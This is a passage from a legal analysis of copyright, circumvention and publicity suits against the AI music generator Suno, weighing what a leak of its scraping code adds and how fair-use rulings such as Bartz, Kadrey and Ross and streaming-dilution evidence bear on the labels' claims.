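| Jason Isbell and others | By 2 September 2026 | Use of musicians' identities | None apparent |
| Elvis Presley Enterprises and others | 6 November 2026 | Copying, circumvention and imitation of Presley's voice | Probably some |
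| Eight Mile Style and Martin Affiliated (Eminem's songs) | 6 November 2026 | Copying, circumvention and removal of ownership details | Probably some |

The case of country singer Tony Justice shows how far an outsider could get without the leak. His amended complaint, *Justice v. Suno First Am Complaint* (2025), came three days after the labels asked to add their circumvention claim, and it borrows from their case. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Justice v. Suno* (2026), Justice and his co-plaintiffs accused Suno of improperly downloading their songs from YouTube, training on them and generating music that was the same or substantially similar. Suno asked the court to dismiss three of the four claims, but Judge Saylor dismissed only the one under Tennessee consumer law. According to Music Business Worldwide, he let the YouTube claim go ahead based on his ruling for the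 labels two days earlier.

The judge ruled five weeks after the leak became public, but on a complaint that Justice had filed ten months before the leak. An independent musician could therefore get a YouTube claim past a motion to dismiss with what was already public in September 2025. This weakens the idea that the leak mainly helps people who lack the labels' access, at least for YouTube claims.

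The leak adds even less to the other two early American suits. Poseidon Wave Media, the company behind an independent duo called The American Dollar, complains about lost licensing income (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno sued by Poseidon Wave Media*), which a log of Suno's downloads doesn't show. Jamendo, the other plaintiff, had already identified the dataset it believed Suno had used.

Of the copyright cases, the leak has so far most clearly affected the one brought by Gerencia 360 Music, an independent record label and publisher in California that specialises in Regional Mexican and Latin music. Gerencia sued both Suno and Bright Data in federal court in San Francisco. Gerencia 360 Music's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) cites 404 Media for the platforms that Suno scraped, the size of the "youtube_music" dataset and the proxies, and says that Bright Data's role "was not publicly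 known" until the hack. Without the leak, Gerencia could still have sued Suno on much the same grounds as Justice, but it would have had no apparent reason to sue Bright Data. Having Bright Data as a defendant is valuable to Gerencia because the company took in more than $300 million in 2025, according to the complaint.

Gerencia relies mainly on other evidence to show that Suno copied Gerencia's songs. It quotes Suno's 2024 answer and argues that a company that collected nearly everything "very likely" collected some of the most widely distributed songs in the genre. It also says that many of its works appear in the datasets published by *The Atlantic*. This argument combines titles and sources in the way described above and has the same gap. It may be enough for a complaint, but at trial Gerencia would need matches for its own songs from Suno's files.

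Gerencia also claims more for the leak in its complaint than 404 Media reported. It says public sources confirm that Suno took its works from services such as Spotify, SoundCloud and Tidal, but none of these is among the datasets in the published code. It also says Suno used Bright Data's proxies to scrape YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius, whereas 404 Media connected the proxies only with YouTube and could not tell how Suno had obtained the rest. Gerencia may be right, but the leak doesn't establish either point.

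Gerencia's case against Bright Data has a further difficulty. Gerencia alleges that the services Bright Data provided to Suno "are only good for copyright infringement", but the same complaint cites two California rulings that Bright Data did not breach X's or Meta's terms by scraping public data. Gerencia responds that copying songs is very different from collecting public information. That is true of what Suno is accused of doing, but Bright Data will presumably say that it sold Suno the same tools as everyone else. Gerencia will have to show that Bright Data knew what Suno was using them for, and so far it only infers this from Bright Data's other AI customers and the publicity around AI training.

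The dataset named after Genius could matter more to Gerencia than to Universal and Sony, because the labels are suing only over recordings, while Gerencia also owns compositions, including their lyrics. Gerencia says in its complaint that it licenses lyrics to a website that displays them with the title and the songwriters' names, and it accuses both defendants of removing such details. The dataset is relevant to that accusation, but the hours logged for it show only that Suno had audio. 404 Media's report that Suno also scraped lyrics would help Gerencia more if discovery confirms it.

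Isbell's suit does not depend on any of this. Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026) reports that the suit's claims all concern publicity rights, meaning a person's control over the commercial use of their identity. The musicians accuse Suno of encoding their identities into its model and publicly using their names.

The two most recent suits come from the owners of rights in Elvis Presley's identity and in songs associated with him and with Eminem. *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026) attributes both suits to groups that own music rights, more accurately than *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (So, 2026), which describes Eminem himself as the plaintiff. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that the plaintiffs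 want hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages.

The fullest description of the complaints is *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), which Hetzscholdt labels as the work of ChatGPT-6. It counts 859 compositions in the first suit and 269 in the second. Some in the first, such as Chubby Checker's "Let's Twist Again", have nothing to do with Presley. Presley's representatives also rely on a 2024 Tennessee law that protects people against unauthorised simulations of their voices. The analysis lists "alleged leaked source code" among the kinds of evidence that such plaintiffs now combine, along with tests of the model's output and statements by AI developers. This suggests that the complaints draw on the Suno leak, but the remark is general and quotes neither complaint.

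If Presley's side cites the leak, the a cappella searches may be more useful to it than the totals in hours. One part of the Tennessee law covers technology whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness, and isolated vocals would be good material for training a model to imitate singers. But the reported searches were for a cappella versions of songs in general, so they don't by themselves show that Suno's primary purpose was to reproduce Presley's voice.

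### The Munich judgment

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, has so far got further against Suno than any other plaintiff. It won most of its case in Munich Regional Court I on 31 July 2026, sixteen days after 404 Media's story. The leak can have had little to do with the ruling. CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), a law firm's case summary, says the court held its hearing on 9 March and gave Suno until 7 April to submit written arguments.

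GEMA did not have to prove what Suno trained on because, according to CMS, it was undisputed that Suno had used the six well-known songs at issue. CMS also lists as background facts that Suno took the songs from YouTube by stream ripping and got around the rolling cipher. In Boston, Suno admits the downloading but denies that it unlawfully bypassed anything. If Suno did not contest the claim about the cipher in Munich, the labels could try to use that against it. But German civil courts treat a fact as admitted when the other side does not expressly dispute it, so Suno may just have chosen not to argue the point there. CMS's summary is short and may also have merged the downloading with the bypassing of the cipher.

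The main dispute was over what happened to the songs afterwards. GEMA gave the program each song's title, original lyrics and a musical style, but no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. It said the results were so close to the originals that the model must have memorised them. The labels had used a very similar test in 2024. Suno replied that its model holds only mathematical patterns, that any resemblance came from GEMA's prompts, and that the songs weren't recognisable in the output. It also argued that US fair use covered the training, and that the German court had no jurisdiction over that question.

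The court found that storing the songs in the model infringes the right of reproduction. It also found that delivering them to users in the program's output infringes the right to make a work available to the public. On training, CMS reports only that the court found Suno had ripped the songs from YouTube and used them. The court awarded GEMA damages, ordered Suno to hand over information and barred it from using the songs again without permission.

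None of this binds Judge Saylor, who has to apply American law to claims that do not cover Suno's output. The Munich court rejected Suno's account of what its model contains, and Suno relies on the same account in Boston. But the court rejected it for six very famous songs, after GEMA had typed in their lyrics. That is weak evidence about most of the recordings in Suno's training data, which are much less well known.

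The judgment was not final when CMS summarised it. Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* that Suno disagreed with the judgment and was considering all its options, including an appeal. It is not clear from published reports whether Suno has filed one. If the judgment stands, Suno will have to give GEMA information, which could include details about the use of GEMA's songs that are missing from the leak's totals in hours.

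## Whether training on the recordings was fair use

Suno hardly disputes that it copied commercial music on a huge scale. It argues that the copying was fair under the four factors in section 107 of the US copyright statute: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the market effect. There is no formula for combining them, but judges have tended to give most weight to purpose and market effect. Because fair use is a defence, Suno has to prove it.

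No US court appears to have ruled on fair use for an AI music generator, so both sides argue from cases about other material. In *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, Williams (2026) described the wider question of whether AI training is fair use as still unsettled on 5 November 2026.

### The rulings both sides rely on

The two decisions that help Suno most came from federal judges in San Francisco in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Anthropic's Claude models on books was fair use. He called the training "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose from the one their authors intended, and he compared the model to a reader who learns to write by reading. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains that he did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books. The authors hadn't claimed that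 Claude gave users copies of their work, and Alsup wrote that it would have been a different case if they had.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta with much less enthusiasm. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he also found the use highly transformative, so he reasoned that the thirteen plaintiffs had to win decisively on market harm. They lost because they had no real evidence of it, but Chhabria thought that authors with better evidence would often win. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes that both judges ruled on the facts before them, so neither decision covers AI training in general.

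The labels' best precedent is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. To train it, Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos. The contractor took thousands of the memos' questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2025) rejected Ross's fair-use defence, revising his 2023 ruling in the case. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes this as the first US court decision on how fair use applies to AI training data.

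The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld the result on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with their owner. Ross's system returned passages from existing court opinions and did not generate any text of its own.

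Each cell below names the side that the factor favoured.

| Factor | *Bartz* (training copies) | *Kadrey* | *Ross*, trial court | *Ross*, appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Ross | Ross, slightly |
| Amount copied | Anthropic | Meta | Ross | Thomson Reuters |
| Market effect | Anthropic | Meta, for lack of evidence | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |
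| Outcome | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use | Not fair use |

None of these rulings binds Judge Saylor, because Massachusetts is in a different federal circuit. The *Ross* ruling probably carries the most weight with him, since it is the only one from an appeals court. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court emphasized that the case was not about generative AI, but that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning on generative AI almost immediately.

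The Third Circuit had reached the opposite result in April 2026 in a case that didn't involve AI, *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (Restrepo, 2026). UpCodes, a website, had republished technical standards after legislatures wrote them into building codes. The court found that this was probably fair use even though UpCodes had copied the standards word for word. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the court ruled this way because the publisher hadn't proved that UpCodes had taken its market. The labels will need to prove that kind of market harm.

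Two pending cases may produce rulings on fair use before Judge Saylor reaches the question. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, Universal's publishing arm and two other publishers are suing over lyrics used to train Claude. They asked for summary judgment in March 2026, and *Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) calls fair use Anthropic's "core" defence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that Judge Eumi Lee heard arguments on 21 October without ruling. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* describes her as open to Anthropic's defence that day, but at a further hearing on 30 October she called its arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

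Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on 4 November a California federal judge dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 further songs. The publishers may file amended claims, and the dismissal does not decide the fair-use motions in the original case.

The other pending case combines several suits against OpenAI in New York. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the case the "latest and most important opportunity" to resolve the dispute and argues that training is fair use. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, filed a brief on the other side.

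### What the copies were for

On the first factor, the labels say that Suno copied music in order to sell music. They can cite *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision under which this factor usually weighs against a commercial use that shares the original's purpose, unless the use has some other justification. The Copyright Alliance argues that *Warhol* undermines many of the older rulings that AI companies rely on. Suno answers that its purpose was different, because people play records to hear them and its engineers ran recordings through a program to extract patterns. It regards the copies as a hidden step towards new songs.

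Alsup and Chhabria accepted much the same argument for language models, but it is harder for Suno to make. A chatbot trained on novels can also draft emails or correct computer code. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said at the October hearing that learning from lyrics helps Claude understand language for work in science, business and education. Suno's program learns from songs to produce more songs, which people mostly listen to for the same reasons they listen to other music.

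The reasoning in the *Ross* appeal would make this worse for Suno. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's view that training was an "intermediate step" towards a competing research service, which made Ross's use "minimally transformative at best". If Judge Saylor also focuses on the finished product rather than the training, he will have to decide what Suno's product is for. The labels would say it supplies recorded music. Suno could say it sells a way to make songs, which a record doesn't provide. Suno can also point out that its program creates new works, which copyright law is meant to encourage, whereas Ross's only retrieved existing ones.

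The leaked details do not clearly favour either side. If the tags in the "ytm_tagged" dataset were genres or moods, the program would have learned from them to connect a request for a sad country song with the right sort of sound. That would support Suno's claim that it wanted general patterns, but it would also suggest that Suno valued the recordings for the same expressive qualities that attract listeners. The a cappella searches may help the labels more, because they suggest that Suno wanted clean examples of singing, the most personal part of many recordings. But a program can also use isolated vocals to learn the general features of singing voices.

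The presence of Pond5 and Jamendo on the list may be a more useful part of the leak for the labels. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how Ross defended its copying by citing software cases, including *Sega v. Accolade*. In that case, a court allowed Accolade to copy Sega's game code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console, because there was no other way to get at the unprotected parts of the code. The Third Circuit replied that "ease is not a justification for copying," since Ross had used the headnotes because they were quicker, when it could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions.

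Suno's version of this argument is better than Ross's. Nobody owns the general sound of jazz, and a program can hardly learn it without processing jazz recordings. But the labels can answer that Suno didn't need to use *their* recordings without permission. Pond5 and Jamendo both license music, so Suno's programmers evidently knew of catalogues it could pay to use. Suno's claim that it built v6 from licensed music strengthens that answer. Suno would have to show that the music it could have licensed in 2023 was not enough, either because there was too little of it or because it didn't sound like what people wanted to hear.

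### Creative works, copied whole

The labels should win the second factor fairly easily, because copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones and commercial songs are plainly creative. Suno can argue that it wanted only the unprotected patterns in the recordings and that the labels had already published the recordings, but neither argument is likely to win it this factor. The factor may not matter much, since the authors won it in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* and still lost on training. The leak adds almost nothing here, because no one doubts that the songs on YouTube Music are creative.

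On the third factor, the labels allege that Suno copied each recording in full, and the average clip length implied by the leaked figures supports them. Suno usually answers that nobody heard those copies, and that the amount copied matters less when the public can't access it. Bibas accepted a similar argument for Ross because its search engine never showed users a headnote. Alsup and Chhabria also thought it reasonable to copy whole books for a transformative purpose, since training a language model takes a lot of complete text.

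The Third Circuit disagreed with Bibas on this factor but upheld his result. According to Brinsa, Ross had argued that it took only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court answered that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had taken more than it needed. A label could make the same argument about each song Suno copied, whatever fraction of Universal's catalogue those songs represent.

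The third factor, the amount copied, usually follows the first, the purpose of the use, because how much a company needs to copy depends on what it is entitled to do. If Judge Saylor finds Suno's purpose transformative, he will probably accept that Suno had to use whole songs. A program trained only on ten-second excerpts could not learn how a chorus returns after a verse. If he finds that the purpose was to replace recorded music, he has little reason to let Suno copy any part of a song.

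The scale of the training is harder for Suno to explain. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright suits, reports that Suno has asked the court to keep secret the number of audio files the labels say it trained on. The leaked clip counts add little to what Suno had already admitted. Suno can argue that a program that learns general patterns needs a vast number of examples and that no single song matters much.

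In *Concord*, Anthropic argues that it trained Claude on the publishers' lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) reports that the publishers replied that a company with no particular need for their lyrics has no justification for copying them. Suno faces the same difficulty, because playing down its need for the labels' songs makes it harder to explain why it took them. Suno could reply that if every owner could make this objection, a company that needs a large collection could never build one. Judge Lee's eventual answer to this question would be useful to both sides in Boston.

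### Imitating a sound without copying the recording

US law treats recordings differently from most other creative works. Under section 114(b) of the copyright statute, the owner of a recording can stop people from duplicating its actual sounds, but not from making a new recording of similar sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate those in the copyrighted sound recording". A band can re-record "Johnny B. Goode" with a guitarist and singer who sound exactly like Chuck Berry, and the record company has no copyright claim. The band needs permission only for the composition. If the band instead sampled the opening guitar part from Berry's record, it would be copying the recording itself.

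Suno has relied on this rule since its first answer to the labels. It says that its program generates new sounds, so its songs are lawful however closely they resemble famous records. This probably helps explain why the labels do not currently claim that Suno's output infringes. Owners of compositions, such as GEMA's members, can make that claim more freely because section 114(b) does not limit their rights.

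The rule protects a new recording only if it "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds", and Congress wrote those words in the 1970s with human performers in mind. A label could argue that sounds from a program trained on its recordings are not independent of them. The argument would be strongest where the output seems to contain a piece of the original audio, as when Suno's program produced CashMoneyAP's audio signature though the user hadn't asked for it. For ordinary output, which resembles existing music only in style, Suno has the better reading of the statute.

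Other plaintiffs have gone further than the labels by claiming that Suno's outputs infringe their songs. According to MLex's *Suno narrows AI music claims in US* (2026), Suno argued that Tony Justice and his co-plaintiffs had not plausibly identified any output "substantially similar" to their songs. Judge Saylor let their copyright claims proceed, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that an output infringes.

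The labels say that Suno's songs are taking their listeners, but they are not asking the court to find any of those songs unlawful. They have to show instead that this harm makes Suno's earlier, hidden copying unfair. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth fair use factor, particularly market dilution, the theory that AI songs harm a recording's market by flooding it with competing music even when none of them copies the recording.

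### Whether a flood of lawful songs counts as harm

The fourth factor is the effect of the use on "the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work". In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a 1994 case about a rap parody, the Supreme Court held that "the cognizable harm is market substitution" (extract in Open Casebook). Courts therefore count sales lost because people choose the new work instead of the original, but not sales lost because a scathing parody makes people dislike the original.

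In an ordinary case, the substitute contains something copied from the original. The labels don't allege this about Suno's songs, so apart from lost licence fees, they rely mainly on dilution. In their 2024 complaint, they said that AI songs would overrun their catalogues, compete for plays and shrink the royalties paid to artists. The RIAA and the National Music Publishers' Association made a similar argument in support of Thomson Reuters, telling the court that AI files "flood streaming platforms" and "displace human-authored music", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (2026). Thomson Reuters won because Ross was building a direct substitute for Westlaw, so the court did not need to adopt the flooding theory.

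Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about dilution. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* feared an explosion of competing books, and Alsup answered that they might as well complain about schools that teach children to write. In his view, copyright does not protect authors against competition. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison, because a person who learns to write produces a few books, while a model lets millions of people produce countless books with little effort. He wrote that dilution could often decide such cases in the authors' favour. But the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had not supported the theory with evidence, so his remarks on it were not necessary to his decision.

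Suno will argue that Alsup's view fits music especially well. Congress decided that anyone may imitate a recording, so the law already accepts competition from imitations. Letting the labels use the fourth factor to stop that competition would give them some of the control that section 114(b) denies them. The labels can reply that section 114(b) permits imitation by people who make their own sounds and does not mention duplicating the original along the way. A tribute band, for example, can imitate a recording without storing millions of other people's recordings on a server. Both readings are reasonable, and the statute doesn't clearly settle which harms a judge may count when the copying is private and the competing product is lawful.

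Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has a broader objection. National Law Review's *Universal Music Group May Have Admitted "Dilution" Theory in Copyright Infringement Case* (2026), written by the technology lobby group Chamber of Progress, quotes his argument that dilution treats every output as harming every work used in training. Authors cannot own genres, he says, and a rule that lets them suppress non-infringing works may violate the First Amendment. The objection is serious but somewhat overstates the theory. A court that accepts dilution considers the effects of AI songs when deciding whether the developer needed permission to copy the training material, without making the songs themselves unlawful.

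Chamber of Progress also gives a misleading account of the US Copyright Office's view. In a May 2025 report, the Office called dilution "uncharted territory" but said it thought the fourth factor should include this kind of harm, because the statute refers to any effect on the market. Judges don't have to follow the Office's view, but the labels can cite it as support.

*Fair Use Factor Four* (2024) discusses the statute's separate reference to the "value" of the work. It observes that some courts have considered the prospects of a plaintiff's works in general, rather than only the work copied, and predicts more such cases in the digital environment. The labels need something like this approach, since it would be very difficult to show that people stopped playing one particular B.B. King record because of Suno.

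Streaming gives the labels an argument that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked. Chhabria thought that AI books would probably do little to the sales of Agatha Christie but might keep the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. If the same were true of records, it would be a problem for the labels, since many of the 560 recordings in the first suit are famous. But streaming services commonly pool royalties and divide them by share of plays, so a play of an AI song can reduce the payment for a Chuck Berry record even if all of Berry's fans go on listening to him. The size of that reduction is still an open question.

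### What the streaming figures show

The labels' second suit cites a Deezer finding that AI tracks passed half of daily uploads in July 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide, Deezer was then receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from over 50,000, or 34% of the total, in November 2025. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) says that AI tracks exceed half of uploads on peak days.

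These figures show that generators have made it very cheap to put music on a streaming service and that the supply grew by about 80% in eight months, but they don't show that anyone listens to it. A track with no plays earns nothing from the royalty pool, although enough such tracks might make new human artists harder to find. Deezer's count also covers every AI generator, so it doesn't show how many of the tracks came from Suno or how many exist because Suno trained on the labels' recordings.

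Listening figures are more relevant and much less favourable to the labels. Deezer says that AI tracks draw 1–3% of streams, and that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. This generally means that someone used software to play tracks repeatedly and collect the royalties. If 85% of current AI streams were also fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up about 0.15–0.45% of all streams. The true figure could be higher, because 85% was the upper end for an earlier year.

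Suppose a service pays out $100 million in royalties and AI tracks account for 2% of plays. If every play counts, $2 million goes to AI tracks instead of other recordings. If the service detects and excludes fraud at the 85% rate, that amount falls to about $300,000. Universal and Sony would bear only part of either loss, and Suno would be responsible for only part of it.

Fraudulent plays that escape detection take money from artists, but it is doubtful that they count as substitution in the sense of *Campbell*, because no listener has chosen an AI song over a human one. Suno would also blame the fraudsters, who could run the same scheme with music they had recorded themselves. The labels could answer that cheap AI music makes the scheme easier to hide, because a fraudster can spread the plays over thousands of tracks.

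The low share of genuine listening doesn't prove that the labels have suffered no harm, either. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so its users are less likely to come across them than users of a service that treats all music alike. Its figures also exclude listening inside Suno's own app and licensing fees lost when advertisers or film-makers generate tracks instead of licensing them. Suno may well do the most damage in that licensing market, since a buyer who wants inoffensive background music has little reason to care who made it. The fourth factor also covers potential markets, so the labels may rely on future losses if they can show that these are likely.

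The most damaging evidence on this point comes from Universal's chief digital officer, Michael Nash, who told investors in March 2026 that genuine consumption of AI music was "less than 0.5%" and that royalty dilution was not a material issue for Universal's revenue. By then, 60,000 AI tracks were already arriving each day, so Universal can't easily say that the influx had yet to begin. Nash's figure is close to the estimate above, but he may have been using Deezer's data, in which case it is not independent confirmation.

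National Law Review's headline goes too far in suggesting that Nash may have admitted the theory is baseless. Executives have good reasons to reassure investors, and a loss that is immaterial to Universal's accounts could still matter to a court or to a less successful artist. But Suno's lawyers read his comments into the record at a hearing on 12 March. Magistrate Judge Levenson refused the labels' request to stop Suno from seeking the data behind the comments.

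The publishers in *Concord* face the same lack of evidence. EconoTimes reports that they counted nearly 120,000 requests to Claude for synthetic lyrics over six months, and that Judge Lee asked how Claude's lyric writing supports their claim that demand for their songs is under threat. Suno's whole business is music, so the labels should find it easier to show that its product competes with theirs, but they still have to connect that competition to lost income. Before the *Ross* appeal, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than the big AI developers compete with the parties suing them. Montgomery-Reeves recorded that some law firms had switched from Westlaw to Ross, but the labels have not publicly identified comparable customers.

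The labels must also address causation. If Suno could have built a program nearly as good from music it was free to use, most of the competing songs would have appeared anyway, and the unlicensed copying would explain little of the harm. The labels would prefer to ask what would happen if every developer copied as Suno did, and *Campbell* supports them because it requires courts to consider the effect of such conduct if it became widespread. Even then, they would benefit from evidence that the copied recordings made Suno's songs better substitutes for their own. The most direct test would be to compare models trained with and without major-label music. The leaked code lists what Suno collected but contains no sales or listening data, so the evidence will have to come from the companies' own records and their experts.

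## Whether the source of the copies counts against fair use

If Judge Saylor decides that downloading the recordings needed a separate justification, Suno could lose the copying claims even if the training was fair use. The leak bears more directly on this question than on any other part of the fair-use dispute, because the stolen code is largely a record of where Suno got its audio.

The labels did not raise Suno's YouTube downloads in court until September 2025, four months after learning of them. In between, Alsup ruled that Anthropic's library of pirated books was not fair use, and Anthropic agreed to pay the authors $1.5 billion. Music Business Worldwide wrote that the labels' new allegations appeared to be directly connected to that settlement, which seems right. In their amended complaint, UMG and Sony don't cite *Bartz* or set the argument out in full, but they do call stream ripping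 the key means of Suno's "first infringing act". With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suno obtained the recordings from YouTube unlawfully.
2. Downloading a song is one use of it and training a model on it is another, so each needs its own justification.
3. Downloading a song in order to have a copy has no new purpose. It only saves the cost of a copy that Suno could have paid for.
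4. Suno is therefore liable for the downloads even if the training was fair.

If this argument succeeds, a ruling that training is fair use would do little to reduce the damages the labels could recover. Courts award statutory damages for each recording, however many copies the defendant made of it, so one unlawful download of a song would expose Suno to the full range of statutory damages for that recording.

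### Two rulings on pirated books

Judge Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from three pirate collections in 2021 and 2022. Anthropic later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It kept both sets of files in a permanent "research library", and its engineers copied selections from that library to train Claude.

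In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled on each kind of copy separately. He found that the training copies were fair use and made no exception for those that came from pirated files. The scans were also fair use, because each one replaced a printed book that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed. He ruled against Anthropic on the pirated library copies. The company had kept books that it never trained on, or had finished training on, in case they proved useful for something else. Complete Music Update therefore overstates the ruling when it says that training was fair only if Anthropic started with legitimately sourced books.

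Alsup went further in one passage, doubting that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the file immediately and then deleted it. That rule would strongly favor the labels, but he said he did not need to decide the case on it, so even judges who agree with his ruling need not follow that passage.

Anthropic had cited earlier cases in which courts excused the first copy because of what the copier later did with it. Alsup said those cases were different because a search engine had deleted its full-size copies of pictures after making thumbnails, and Accolade had bought the Sega game cartridges it took apart. He also rejected the idea that an exciting product excuses every "back-end step, invisible to the public", a phrase from Anthropic's brief. In its September 2026 answer, Suno describes its training process in nearly the same words.

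Chhabria, a judge of the same court, disagreed with him two days later in the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books, but found that publishers generally didn't hold the rights it needed. It then downloaded the books from pirate libraries. Chhabria accepted that downloading and training were different uses, but held that a court must judge a download by its ultimate purpose. Meta downloaded the books to train its Llama models, so the downloads were as transformative as the training.

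He also thought that calling the downloads piracy "begs the question", because the purpose of a fair-use defence is to determine whether the copying was unlawful. He gave the example of a researcher who downloads books from a pirate library to write an article about pirate libraries, which would almost certainly be fair use.

The two judges disagreed about the law, but they also had different evidence. Anthropic's staff had written that they would store everything forever. The authors suing Meta could not show that it had downloaded any book for a purpose unrelated to training. A judge in Boston could therefore draw on both rulings, treating downloads for training as part of the training but refusing to excuse a general library. Suno would do well under that approach unless the labels can show that it built such a library.

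### How Suno's downloads compare

| | Anthropic | Meta | Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed source | Pirate book collections | Pirate book collections | YouTube |
| Did the owners put the works there? | No | No | Yes, in the case of the labels' official uploads |
| Attempts to get a licence | A few emails, after the pirated downloads | Yes, then abandoned | None, according to the labels |
| Purpose beyond training | A permanent research library | None shown | Not publicly known |
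| Ruling on the downloads | Not fair use | Fair use | None yet |

The biggest difference is the source. A pirate library has no right to offer any of its books, and the authors never agreed to give them away. The labels, however, post recordings on artists' official YouTube channels so that people can play them for free. They can't sensibly call YouTube an unlawful source, so they have to argue that Suno took the music from it in an unlawful way.

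The labels have several grounds for arguing that Suno acquired its copies unlawfully, but none is as simple as the piracy in *Bartz*. YouTube's terms forbid unauthorised downloads, but breaking them is normally a contract matter between YouTube and the user, and does not by itself infringe a label's copyright. The labels can say that they never licensed the copies, but Chhabria's objection applies here, because every fair-use case begins with an unlicensed copy. Their best ground is probably the claim that Suno bypassed the rolling cipher, which would make the downloading unlawful for a reason unrelated to fair use. The acquisition argument is therefore much stronger if the circumvention claim succeeds.

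Some of the audio may have come from unauthorized uploads rather than the labels' own channels. The leaked code shows Suno searching YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, which fans often make by removing the instruments from a recording and then post without permission. These uploads are closer to pirated books than official releases are. But the two largest datasets appear to come from YouTube Music, which mostly carries official releases.

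Downloading from YouTube also avoids a concern Chhabria had about pirate libraries. He said it could count against Meta if its downloads had earned the pirates advertising money or helped other people get books without paying. Suno's downloads didn't benefit pirates, though they may have cost the labels a little advertising income, since a download program saves the file without playing the ads around it.

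A pending case against Anthropic may offer a closer comparison. *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong, 2026) reports that two music publishers accuse Anthropic of taking lyrics and sheet music from pirate libraries and scraping the licensed lyrics sites Musixmatch and LyricFind. The publishers say both sites' terms prohibit scraping. Anthropic rejects the allegations and relies on *Bartz* for its right to train. If the court rules on the lyrics sites separately from the pirate libraries, its reasoning would readily apply to scraping YouTube.

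According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Munich court in GEMA's case treated Suno's stream ripping as illegal, but it applied German law, even to training that took place in the United States. German law exempts some copying for data mining, but only if the works are lawfully accessible. The US statute has no equivalent condition, so American judges have to argue about whether the source matters.

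### Whether Suno built a library

The parts of the code that are public look more like preparation for training than like a general library. Suno's programmers sorted the audio into datasets by source, logged the hours in each and planned to filter out anything that wasn't music. But the planned filtering shows that Suno downloaded some files it never intended to train on. Alsup would probably hold those files against Suno if it kept them. Chhabria probably would not, because he treated Meta's trial download of a pirate library as a reasonable first step and said that fair use does not require making the fewest copies possible.

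A music generator has no obvious need for a million hours of podcasts, so the labels could argue that Suno was stockpiling audio for whatever it might build next. This is weak evidence, though, because Suno may have wanted examples of human voices, and the labels don't claim to own any podcasts.

Suno still had its training files in November 2025, but that proves very little, because it had to preserve them once the record labels sued. Its handling of the files before the lawsuit would reveal more. The labels would want to know whether Suno deleted audio after each round of training, who could open the files, and whether anyone used them for other work. In *Bartz*, hundreds of engineers had access to the library and some had made further copies.

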